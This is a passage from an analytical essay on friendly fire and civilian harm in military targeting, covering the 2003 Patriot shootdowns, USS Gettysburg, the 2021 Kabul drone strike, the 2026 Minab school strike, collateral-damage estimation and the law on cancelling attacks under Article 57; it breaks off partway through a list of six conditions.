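Electronic identification is harder for a foot soldier than for an aircraft. An aircraft has plenty of electrical power, room for antennas and usually empty sky around it. A foot soldier has to carry his own batteries, the enemy may locate him if he transmits, and a wall, a hill or his own body can block the signal.

The person being identified is also close to other people. Suppose a rifle sends its identification query in a beam one degree wide. At 500 metres the beam is about nine metres across, so a correct reply means that a friend is somewhere in that nine-metre strip. In a fight over a house, an enemy could easily be in the strip too. A soldier who held fire because of the reply would spare them both, and one who fired anyway might shoot the friend.

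Appearance helps less when both armies use the same equipment. In Ukraine both sides use tanks of Soviet design and the same models of commercial drone, and many soldiers have worn coloured tape to show which side they are on. Mud can cover the tape, and enemy soldiers can wear the same colour. A soldier who hears a small drone overhead often can't tell whose it is. Even if software recognised a tank or a quadcopter perfectly, that would not show which army owned it. And once a drone has lost its link and is finishing an attack by itself, nobody can radio it to stop the attack if the men below are on its own side.

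Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. He contrasts a city street full of rubble, civilians and camouflaged enemies with the sky, where he thinks it is "straightforward" for sensors to tell things apart. He is right that the street is harder, but the record of air defence since 2003 suggests that telling things apart in the sky is also harder than he thinks.

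### The Patriot cases of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that combines a radar, a control station and guided missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March 2003 two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

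The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many causes, which the Ministry of Defence summarised. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit may not have shown it. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could try only Mode 4. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it was relying on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado kept to the published height and speed for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the Patriots were.

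The software's criteria also contributed. Programmers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in the world, and made them so broad that a descending jet could fit. The board thought they should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might miss an unexpected missile, but that looks like a reasonable risk when many friendly aircraft are flying.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the operators had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

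On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the jet as a tactical ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. A ballistic missile follows a very different path from a returning jet, and Hawley notes that the Army had let crews keep believing that Patriot would never confuse the two.

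In another incident, which killed nobody, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16 and the pilot bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which seems to describe the same event, reported at the time that a Patriot had labelled an F-16 hostile on 25 March but had not fired. The software made the first mistake, and the pilot made the second by assuming that the battery was an enemy missile system because it was tracking him.

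The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed all of these incidents. Its public summary gives no decision time for the crew that shot down the F/A-18 or for the F-16's pilot. It describes Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software.

Hawley's review explains how the Army came to work this way. As engineers automated more of Patriot, the operators were left with whatever the software couldn't handle, and nobody worked out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The engineers didn't fully fix this, and the crews' training didn't cover it. The crews practised routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key posts. Over the previous twelve years the crews' training had concentrated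 on ballistic missiles, and the Army conceded in a briefing quoted by Government Executive that some of the skills needed to follow other traffic had "atrophied".

Hawley calls the result automation bias, though he warns against putting much of the blame on operators who did what the Army had taught them. The Patriot cases are therefore poor evidence that adding a person makes a weapon safe. A person was already supervising the battery that shot down the Tornado, but the crew had no source of information other than the screen, which was wrong.

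Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw "no reason ever to fire at an airplane" because the Iraqi air force was not flying, he told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. That is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough for the crew that fired on the Tornado. Their screen displayed the aircraft as a missile, and Iraq did have missiles, so they had to doubt the classification before they could apply Postol's rule.

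### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board compared the 41,000 friendly flights in the thirty days of the campaign with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, and rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It estimated that the roughly sixty Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen more than once.

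As with the surrender detector, a small error rate matters a great deal when most of what a system sees is something it should leave alone. Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%. Measured that way, Patriot left 99.995% of friendly flights alone. But two of the eleven engagements by American units were against friends, which is 18%, a rate that the Army considered unacceptable. (Many of the flights never came near a Patriot, so the error rate for those that did was higher than 0.005%.)

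If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, two of the 902 engagements, or about 0.2%, would have been against friendly aircraft. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. In 2003 the Army was using a system built for such attacks in a war where nearly everything in the air was American or allied.

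The same arithmetic shows that a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose that 1% of the friendly flights failed to answer a query. Then 410 friendly flights and nine missiles would have given no reply, so 98% of the missing replies would have involved friendly flights. The 1% is invented, but the board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that the military had never found the resolve to fix it.

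The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting the batteries to other radars and giving operators more control. Hawley adds that the board wanted crews to train on confusing, surprising scenarios. Giving operators more control makes sense only alongside the other changes, because an operator with more authority but the same information on screen will probably make the same decision.

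### USS Gettysburg

More than twenty years later, an American warship made a similar mistake. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had just fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group. Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier for a cruise missile and fired a missile at it. The jet's two airmen saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit.

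A minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot switched on the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the Navy's investigation. Both crews survived.

Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off during the voyage, and the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working that night. The ship's data link, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, had also dropped out repeatedly in the hours before. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

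Human factors made things worse. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. Some of the crew ignored or never heard calls to cease fire. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning roughly that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was happening too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

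The investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given everything available to him, even allowing for the faulty equipment. That judgement seems fair, because a captain can find out whether his IFF works. The case also shows how much a person's ability to correct a machine depends on other machines. The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use.

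### The 2026 war with Iran

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected safely (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said it was investigating.

Later reports blame a Kuwaiti fighter. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites an account, based on three unnamed sources, of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 firing three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* adds that Iran shot down one of the F-15E pilots again about a month later. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots, who have an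 obvious reason to take credit, claimed on state television in June that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp.

If the reports are right, the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, rather than a long-range missile battery, shot down the three American F-15Es by mistake. According to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's triple friendly fire shootdown gets stranger by the day*, small missiles probably hit the jets from behind. If those were heat-seekers, which give off no radar signal, the F-15E crews may not have known they were under attack until the missiles exploded, and so may have had no chance to correct the pilot. Official findings on why he fired don't appear to be public.

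An American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and an uncrewed boat rescued the pilot. The cause is still under official investigation, but people familiar with the initial review believe that another American fighter shot the jet down, according to Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reports that Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while an Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army.

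These cases show that people still misidentify large, familiar aircraft in the setting that Ramos considers easy, but they do not give an error rate for human pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged in the war, including the three F-15Es, but calculating a rate would require the number of times pilots met a friendly aircraft and held their fire, which nobody publishes.

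### What machines do better

Machines have more of an advantage in avoiding friendly fire than in recognising surrender, because friendly troops can carry transmitters that identify them and have good reason to want the transmitters to work.

A tracker can report its position every few seconds, which a frightened radio operator can't do. Software doesn't get tired, so it applies the same checks at any hour. It can also test its own equipment. After the loss of the Tornado, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning that would show every kind of IFF failure, and for an IFF check with a controller after each take-off. An autonomous weapon could go further and be programmed not to treat a missing IFF reply as hostile whenever its own interrogator was faulty.

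An uncrewed weapon can also wait longer before firing, because it has no crew to protect. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. If the battery had been uncrewed, waiting a few more seconds might have lost the army a radar, but would probably have saved two airmen. The case for waiting is weaker when the battery is protecting a city or a column of troops, because people could be killed if it fires too late.

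The most direct safeguard is a fire-inhibit zone, an area around each known friend into which the weapon will not fire. Armies have long drawn no-fire areas on paper maps, but software can move the zone with the unit. Because the zone is based on location, it can prevent strikes caused by a wrong grid reference or mistaken identity, and strikes whose blast would reach friendly troops.

The zone has to be large enough to cover wherever the friend might be when the weapon lands. If $L$ is the distance at which the weapon can hurt someone, $e$ the error in the reported position, $v$ the friend's top speed and $t$ the time between the last report and the impact, the radius should be at least

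$$R = L + e + vt$$

The table assumes, for illustration, that $L$ and $e$ add up to 50 metres.

| Time from last report to impact | Soldier on foot (5 km/h) | Vehicle (40 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 57 m | 106 m |
| 1 minute | 133 m | 717 m |
| 10 minutes | 883 m | 6.7 km |

With fresh reports, a soldier's zone is small enough to be practical in most fights. If the enemy trench is a hundred metres away, the weapon can attack it when the soldier's last report is five seconds old, but not when it is a minute old. A platoon about to be overrun may want fire inside its own zone, so someone needs the authority to shrink it. Jamming is a harder problem because the zones keep growing when reports stop arriving, until the weapon can hardly fire at all. A designer who caps their size accepts that the weapon may hit friends who have moved outside them.

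The zones also protect only friendly units whose positions are on the map. The lost patrol would be safe if its tracker worked, because the tracker can transmit the right coordinates even when the patrol does not know where it is. If the tracker's battery had died an hour earlier, a weapon that relied on the zones would have no more information to stop it from firing than the gun crew had before the radio message.

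## Civilians who move into danger

An army can give its own soldiers trackers and keep a no-fire zone around each of them, but civilians don't report their positions to anyone. Planners have to estimate how many people a weapon will hurt based on the last observation of the area. That estimate can become outdated in the time a child takes to cross a street, or over several years without anyone noticing.

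### How planners estimate civilian harm

Planners start with the distance at which a weapon's blast and fragments can hurt people. They draw a circle with that radius around the aim point and list the buildings inside. If the circle includes a clinic, they can consider a smaller warhead, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or another direction of approach. American planners compare weapons this way to comply with the law and their rules of engagement, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*.

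The circle shrinks as the analysis becomes more detailed. Slides on targeting by Van Hoofstat (2017) give radii of 500, 200, 100 and 20 metres for the first four levels of an estimate. The fifth level is a casualty estimate.

For that, planners need to know what each building is for, because its function indicates how many people are inside and at what hours. In outline, the expected number of people hurt is

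$$N = \sum_i A_i \, d_i(t) \, k_i$$

where $A_i$ is the floor area of building $i$ that the weapon reaches, $d_i(t)$ is the number of people per square metre in that kind of building at time $t$, and $k_i$ is the fraction of them it would hurt. Suppose a bomb reaches 400 square metres of a school, with one child for every four square metres during lessons, and would hurt 60% of them. At ten in the morning the estimate is 60 children. At two in the morning it is close to zero. A block of flats would show roughly the opposite pattern. (These figures are invented.)

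One of Van Hoofstat's examples is a headquarters in Tripoli marked "D:250, N:12" and "Night time attack only". The numbers are apparently casualty estimates for day and night. If so, waiting until dark cut expected casualties by 95% with the same bomb.

Analysts can't tell from typical figures for a kind of building that a particular school runs an evening class, or that a family has moved into the warehouse next door. They have to watch the place and record its daily routine, which militaries call its pattern of life. A short look reveals little. If someone comes out into a courtyard at random, once an hour on average, an analyst who watches for two minutes has about a 3% chance of seeing anyone. The chance rises to 63% after an hour and 95% after three hours.

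Nobody outside the military can say how accurate the estimates are. Defense Daily reports that a 2010 Joint Staff study recommended checking them against the results of strikes, and that a follow-up study in 2018 repeated the recommendation. Such checks could show that planners had been too cautious in some situations and had underestimated deaths in others.

The estimate also deliberately omits some people. The American instruction on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), excludes passers-by and passing cars whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. This is understandable, since planners can't count people they have no way of knowing about, but it means that the number a commander sees before approving an attack doesn't include, for example, a child who runs out of a doorway.

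### Seconds, hours and years

A child can run into the danger area while the missile is in the air. The estimate may have been right at launch, but only someone watching the street when the child runs in could know that it is now wrong.

Within a few hours, a family may come home from a relative's house, or shelling may close one road out of a town and send a crowd down another that had been empty all week. The planners' notes on daily routine are then out of date. Observing the area again shortly before launch would reveal most of these changes, provided the observer checks the new road as well as the old one.

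An army building may become a school over several years. Watching it for the last thirty seconds before a strike might not reveal the change, because children in a classroom are out of sight. The evidence is in newer satellite images, local records and the school's website, which somebody has to compare with the target list.

The two cases also differ in law. The child running towards the ammunition lorry raises a question of proportionality. But unless the enemy is still using it for military purposes, a barracks that has become a school is no longer a lawful target, and the rule of distinction forbids attacking it however carefully planners estimate the harm to the neighbours.

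### A missile with thirty seconds to fly

Suppose a missile flies for 30 seconds and is dangerous within 20 metres of where it lands. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 90 metres in that time. Anyone who can run that fast and is within 110 metres of the target when the missile is released could therefore be in the danger area when it lands.

In general, if the danger radius is $r$, the flight time $t$ and the person's speed $v$, the radius to watch is $r + vt$, and the area to watch is larger than the danger area by a factor of

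$$\left(\frac{r + vt}{r}\right)^2$$

For the running child this is $(110/20)^2$, or about 30.

| Who is moving | Speed | Distance in 30 seconds | Radius to watch | Area to watch, compared with danger area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | 1.4 m/s | 42 m | 62 m | about 10 times |
| Child running | 3 m/s | 90 m | 110 m | about 30 times |
| Car at 40 km/h | 11 m/s | 333 m | 353 m | about 310 times |

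A shorter missile flight greatly reduces the area to watch. If the flight takes five seconds, the running child covers only 15 metres, and the area to watch is three times the danger area. Walls and fences also reduce the area to watch, because few people can run in a straight line through a town.

An empty danger area at release is therefore only weak evidence that it will be empty at impact. Suppose twelve people are moving about within the 110 metres, none closer than 20 metres to the target, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle when the missile lands. The chance that at least one is in the danger area is about one in three. Real people don't spread out so evenly, but an observer who reports only that the street beside the lorry is clear has not accounted for people who could move into it before the missile lands.

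Watching the larger area also reduces detail. If a camera picture 1,080 pixels high covers 220 metres, each pixel covers about 20 centimetres. Seen from above, a child perhaps 30 centimetres across the shoulders is one or two pixels wide. If the operator zooms in until only the danger area fills the picture, the child is about eight pixels wide, but he won't see her until she is inside it. A second camera would solve this if the army has one available and somebody is watching its picture.

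### Predicting where people will walk

Most people within 110 metres won't run to the target, and a model that predicts movement can help an operator decide whom to watch. The simplest method assumes that people keep their present speed and direction. More complex models use recorded paths to learn how people walk around each other, follow pavements and head for doors. They can predict a spread of likely positions rather than a single path. A boy walking towards the lorry then gets a high probability of being near it at impact, and a woman walking away gets a low one.

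These predictions are most useful over a few seconds. In public tests, a model commonly predicts the next five seconds of a person's path from about three seconds of movement, in places such as campuses and shopping streets. If the model is wrong about a walker's direction by 15 degrees, he will be about two metres to the side of the predicted path after five seconds and about eleven metres after thirty. Eleven metres is enough to move him in or out of the danger area, and in thirty seconds he may also have turned round.

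In the drone-footage tests described earlier, general-purpose models were worse than people at predicting what would happen next, and most had trouble telling which way a pedestrian was facing. Specialised movement predictors, which measure a person's path from one frame to the next, should do better, but the tests didn't include them, and the people in the footage weren't under fire.

Gunfire changes what people are trying to do. On an ordinary afternoon, a man leaving a shop probably goes home or to his car. When shooting starts, he may lie flat, freeze, run for cover or run back for his daughter. The nearest cover may well be a parked lorry. A model trained on how people move on ordinary afternoons would give a low probability to him running there, because hardly anyone in its data takes cover behind a lorry.

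Panic also makes people follow one another, whereas the one-in-three figure is based on the assumption that each person moves independently. If a crowd runs from an explosion together, the danger area may contain nobody or forty people. Blocked streets also push people onto the same route. If rubble has closed the main road, everyone who would have used it comes down the alley beside the target, but a model using last month's map still predicts that they will take the road.

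An attack can draw civilians to the site. Footage of the 2021 strike in Kabul shows neighbours running to the site and throwing water on the fire from nearby roofs. An estimate of how many civilians were present before the first missile would then be no use for deciding whether to fire a second.

These weaknesses matter less if the model can only add caution. An army could treat everyone who could physically reach the danger area as relevant, and use the predictions to choose whom the operator checks first. A wrong prediction would then waste some of the operator's attention. Letting the weapon ignore people whom the model expects to walk away would be much riskier, because the model is least accurate when a street is most dangerous.

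### Kabul, 29 August 2021

American operators watched a car in Kabul for eight hours before destroying it. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound the Americans associated with an Islamic State affiliate, according to the timeline U.S. Central Command (2021) gave in a press briefing.

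The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He spent the day collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and loading containers of water to take home. Analysts mistook the containers for explosives. The investigators attributed this and several other misreadings partly to confirmation bias. Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his home at 4:51 in the afternoon, and a Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

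As precautions, the strike cell, the team in Qatar running the attack, waited until the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it. According to documents that the New York Times obtained in court, described in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), the cell also expected the courtyard's high walls to protect pedestrians in the street. The walls could not protect people inside the courtyard. The cell reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one next to it.

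The missile killed ten civilians, three men and seven children, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021) records that one of the children was two years old.

At least one child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* (2021). Footage released later seems to show the same moment. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a blurry short figure in white beside a taller one in black, about two and a half minutes before the explosion. The picture from one drone shudders about 21 seconds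 before the explosion, which suggests that the launch happened then.

Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, said the child was "100% not obvious" unless you were looking for one. The cameras filmed from above, so it was hard to judge anyone's height. But the operators didn't need to judge age to discover that their estimate was wrong, because they had reported two people and the footage shows several figures moving around the courtyard. Software that only counted people might have raised a warning, although the figures were blurred and sometimes hidden.

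Relatives told the New York Times that children ran to greet Ahmadi when he arrived, and that one got into the car. In the 21 seconds between launch and impact, a child running at 3 metres a second covers 63 metres, far more than the width of most courtyards. So even a correct count of the people there at launch could have been wrong by impact.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said that the strike was not rushed, but also that there had been no time to study the pattern of life. These statements can both be true, because the operators had watched the car for eight hours but had only about two minutes to watch people around it at the house. They had learned almost nothing from the car's movements about who would come out to meet it.

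The CIA was also watching with its own drone and warned that civilians were likely present, possibly including children in the car. Three sources told Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand that the warning came just after launch (*CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure text chat.

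The inspector general found no violation of law, including the law of war. He concluded that execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns led to the deaths, and that the assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate. He recommended a review of how strike teams check for civilians, better information sharing, and steps against confirmation bias, including a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

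He also warned against judging the operators by a slow replay. That is fair, but Khan reports that analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame needed only two to three hours to conclude that the strike had killed at least three children. One person interviewed for the military's first investigation said new intelligence had indicated that the airport attack would be delayed until the next day. The team still feared losing the car. If that intelligence was right, the team may have had time to watch the courtyard for longer.

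The operators mistook Ahmadi for a bomber, and they were also wrong about who was near him. Correcting the first mistake would have saved everyone. But even if he had been a bomber, the operators would still have killed the children because of the second mistake.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified the missile from fragments at the site, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

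The school stood on land once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

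There is weaker evidence about why the US attacked it. By September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, though their accounts agree that old data played a part. Reuters (2026), citing two sources, reported this explanation within two weeks of the strike.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that American targeting data still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that planners used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the planners' imagery was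 older than reported or nobody examined it closely.

United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In their view the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and the failure "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't a court judgment, and the White House dismissed it.

The AI targeting software involved was Palantir's Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data and had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Officials said that staff had entered the site into Maven with its outdated classification, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

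If these accounts are right, the central error was years older than the use of AI, and a person working from the same database could have made it too. The software may still have contributed by removing hours in which someone might have checked, and by giving staff the impression that it had checked for them. There is no public proof of either effect. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that American forces were using AI to process data in the campaign (Amnesty International, 2026), but that doesn't establish what the AI did at Minab.

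The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site. Officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts. But the team's work included mapping the civilians around a target, so a review would at least have given someone a reason to look for a school.

Target lists become less accurate when they aren't reviewed. Suppose 1% of listed sites change to civilian use each year. After seven years without review, about 68 sites on a list of 1,000 are no longer military. If analysts recheck the whole list every year, there are never more than about ten. The 1% is invented, but the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and at that scale even a low error rate can lead to strikes on several civilian buildings in a day. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, also concluded that target lists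 need periodic review in Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*.

Software should be good at some of this work. It can compare images from different years, search local websites and list every target that no analyst has reviewed recently. None of these tasks requires interpreting a gesture in four seconds. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with it said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a tool still needs access to the relevant records, since one that searched only the main database would have missed the analyst's note from 2019.

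### The girl with the goats

In Kabul and Minab the children were plainly protected civilians, and the attackers didn't know they were there. Scharre, who served in Afghanistan as an Army Ranger, describes a harder case in *Army of None*. His sniper team was hiding in the mountains near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six came from a village with two goats. She walked slowly around the team, looking at the soldiers, and left. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The soldiers had heard a chirping sound and taken it for the girl whistling to her goats, but later realised it was a radio and she had been reporting their position.

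The law sets no minimum age for taking a direct part in hostilities, and reporting soldiers' positions to fighters who are about to attack them can count as taking part. So the law may have permitted the team to shoot her, at least if they had known about the radio. While they were in doubt, they had to treat her as a civilian.

When the soldiers later discussed what they should do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child. Scharre thinks killing her would have been wrong even if it was legal, and he worries that a machine built only to follow the law would have done it.

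The law would have permitted the machine to shoot but not required it to, so a designer could forbid attacks on children. That would be a good rule, but the weapon would need to estimate age, which was difficult from above in Kabul. Commanders could also expect the enemy to send more children as scouts. The soldiers' restraint had already put them in danger, since the girl's reports brought armed men to their position.

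The girl's radio is a reason to doubt that better sensors will solve the problem. A weapon that could locate radio signals might have identified what she was doing while the soldiers still thought she was whistling. Unless someone had given it a stricter rule than the law's, this more accurate information would have added to the reasons for killing her.

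## Revising an attack after it has begun

The missile in Kabul flew for about 21 seconds. An operator can often steer a laser-guided missile away from its target during part of a flight like that. The law sometimes requires the operator to do so, but it is possible only if several things work within the same few seconds.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions attackers must take. Most apply before an attack, but Article 57(2)(b) also applies once it is under way. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

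The rule mainly protects civilians. Article 41 prohibits attacking the soldier in the trench at any stage once the attacker should have recognised his surrender. Neither provision protects the lost patrol.

In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) concedes that Article 57(2)(b) can look redundant, since other rules already forbid the attacks it describes. He thinks it is still useful because different people often plan and carry out an attack, and the rule makes clear that both groups have to stop an unlawful one.

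Quéguiner's example of planners changing their minds comes from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when the planners began to doubt that it was military, because the Yugoslav army didn't usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. When reports came back of civilian vehicles among the military ones, NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause, but adds that the planners could still be liable for not doubting the target before the first bombs fell.

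### To whom it must become apparent

The drafters wrote the rule in the passive, which leaves open who has to notice. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners didn't know. Suppose a bomber crew has orders to destroy a command centre and sees a red cross on the roof. The crew must hold off, report the cross and ask for confirmation. If nobody can confirm that the building is military, the crew may not bomb it.

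Some states wanted the duty to apply to fewer people. Switzerland at first accepted it only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, but later withdrew that reservation. The United Kingdom declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

These statements reflect a reasonable worry that one pilot can't always judge whether harm is excessive. If an army destroys every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance, it gains the advantage only when the last bridge is down. A pilot who weighs the harm at his bridge against the value of destroying that bridge alone may wrongly conclude that he should stop. Some commentators therefore put criminal responsibility in such operations only on the people who give the orders. Quéguiner thinks that goes too far. If a tank driver sees a crowd of fleeing civilians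 sheltering under the bridge he is about to shell, he can't assume that the planners knew about them. The driver must at least pause to let them leave, or ask for his orders again.

It is less clear whether attackers have to keep watching the target. At the conference that drafted the treaty, Brazil proposed replacing "becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and later said that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. On that reading, someone who never looked hasn't broken this particular rule, so an army could avoid breaking it by turning off a drone's video.

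Other parts of Article 57 close much of this gap. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians during operations, and those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check the target. Quéguiner also cites the view that they must update their information if time has passed between the planning and the attack. None of these duties explicitly requires anyone to watch a missile until it lands.

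With an autonomous weapon, the duty that applies depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, a drone that has been searching for an hour is in the middle of an attack, and the duty to cancel applies. But a user who receives no picture will not learn of any reason to cancel. If each strike is a new attack, the duty to check the target applies to each one, and nobody is in a position to do so. On either view, the user has to consider before activation whether he will be able to find out about changes in the situation. If he won't, and changes are likely, he may have to use a different weapon.

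Quéguiner's account of the choice of weapons gives this conclusion some support. He argues that an army doesn't have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use them if it already has them and can do so in practice. He admits that most legal writers disagree and leave the choice to the army. His argument concerns precision, but it seems to also cover a weapon that an operator can call off.

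### Six conditions

Stopping an attack that has begun requires six things. In each case below, the lack of one of them was enough to prevent the attacker from stopping the attack.

1. **A sensor shows the change.** The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was watching its screen and could have held fire, but the screen displayed the jet as a missile.
2. **Someone or something attends to it.** In Kabul a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. The operators had the picture and didn't notice her or him.
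3. **Whoever is attending recognises what it means.** The Apache crew in Iraq in 2007 could see that two men wanted to surrender. A lawyer advised that it made no difference because they couldn't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.
4. **That person has the authority to stop the attack.** The CIA had its own drone over Kabul and warned that children might be present. It wasn't the CIA's strike, so its staff could only try to persuade the people who were running it. (By most accounts the warning also came too late.)
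5. **A working link carries the order to the weapon.** In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, the operators of ten attack drones had no way to reach them once they began to search.
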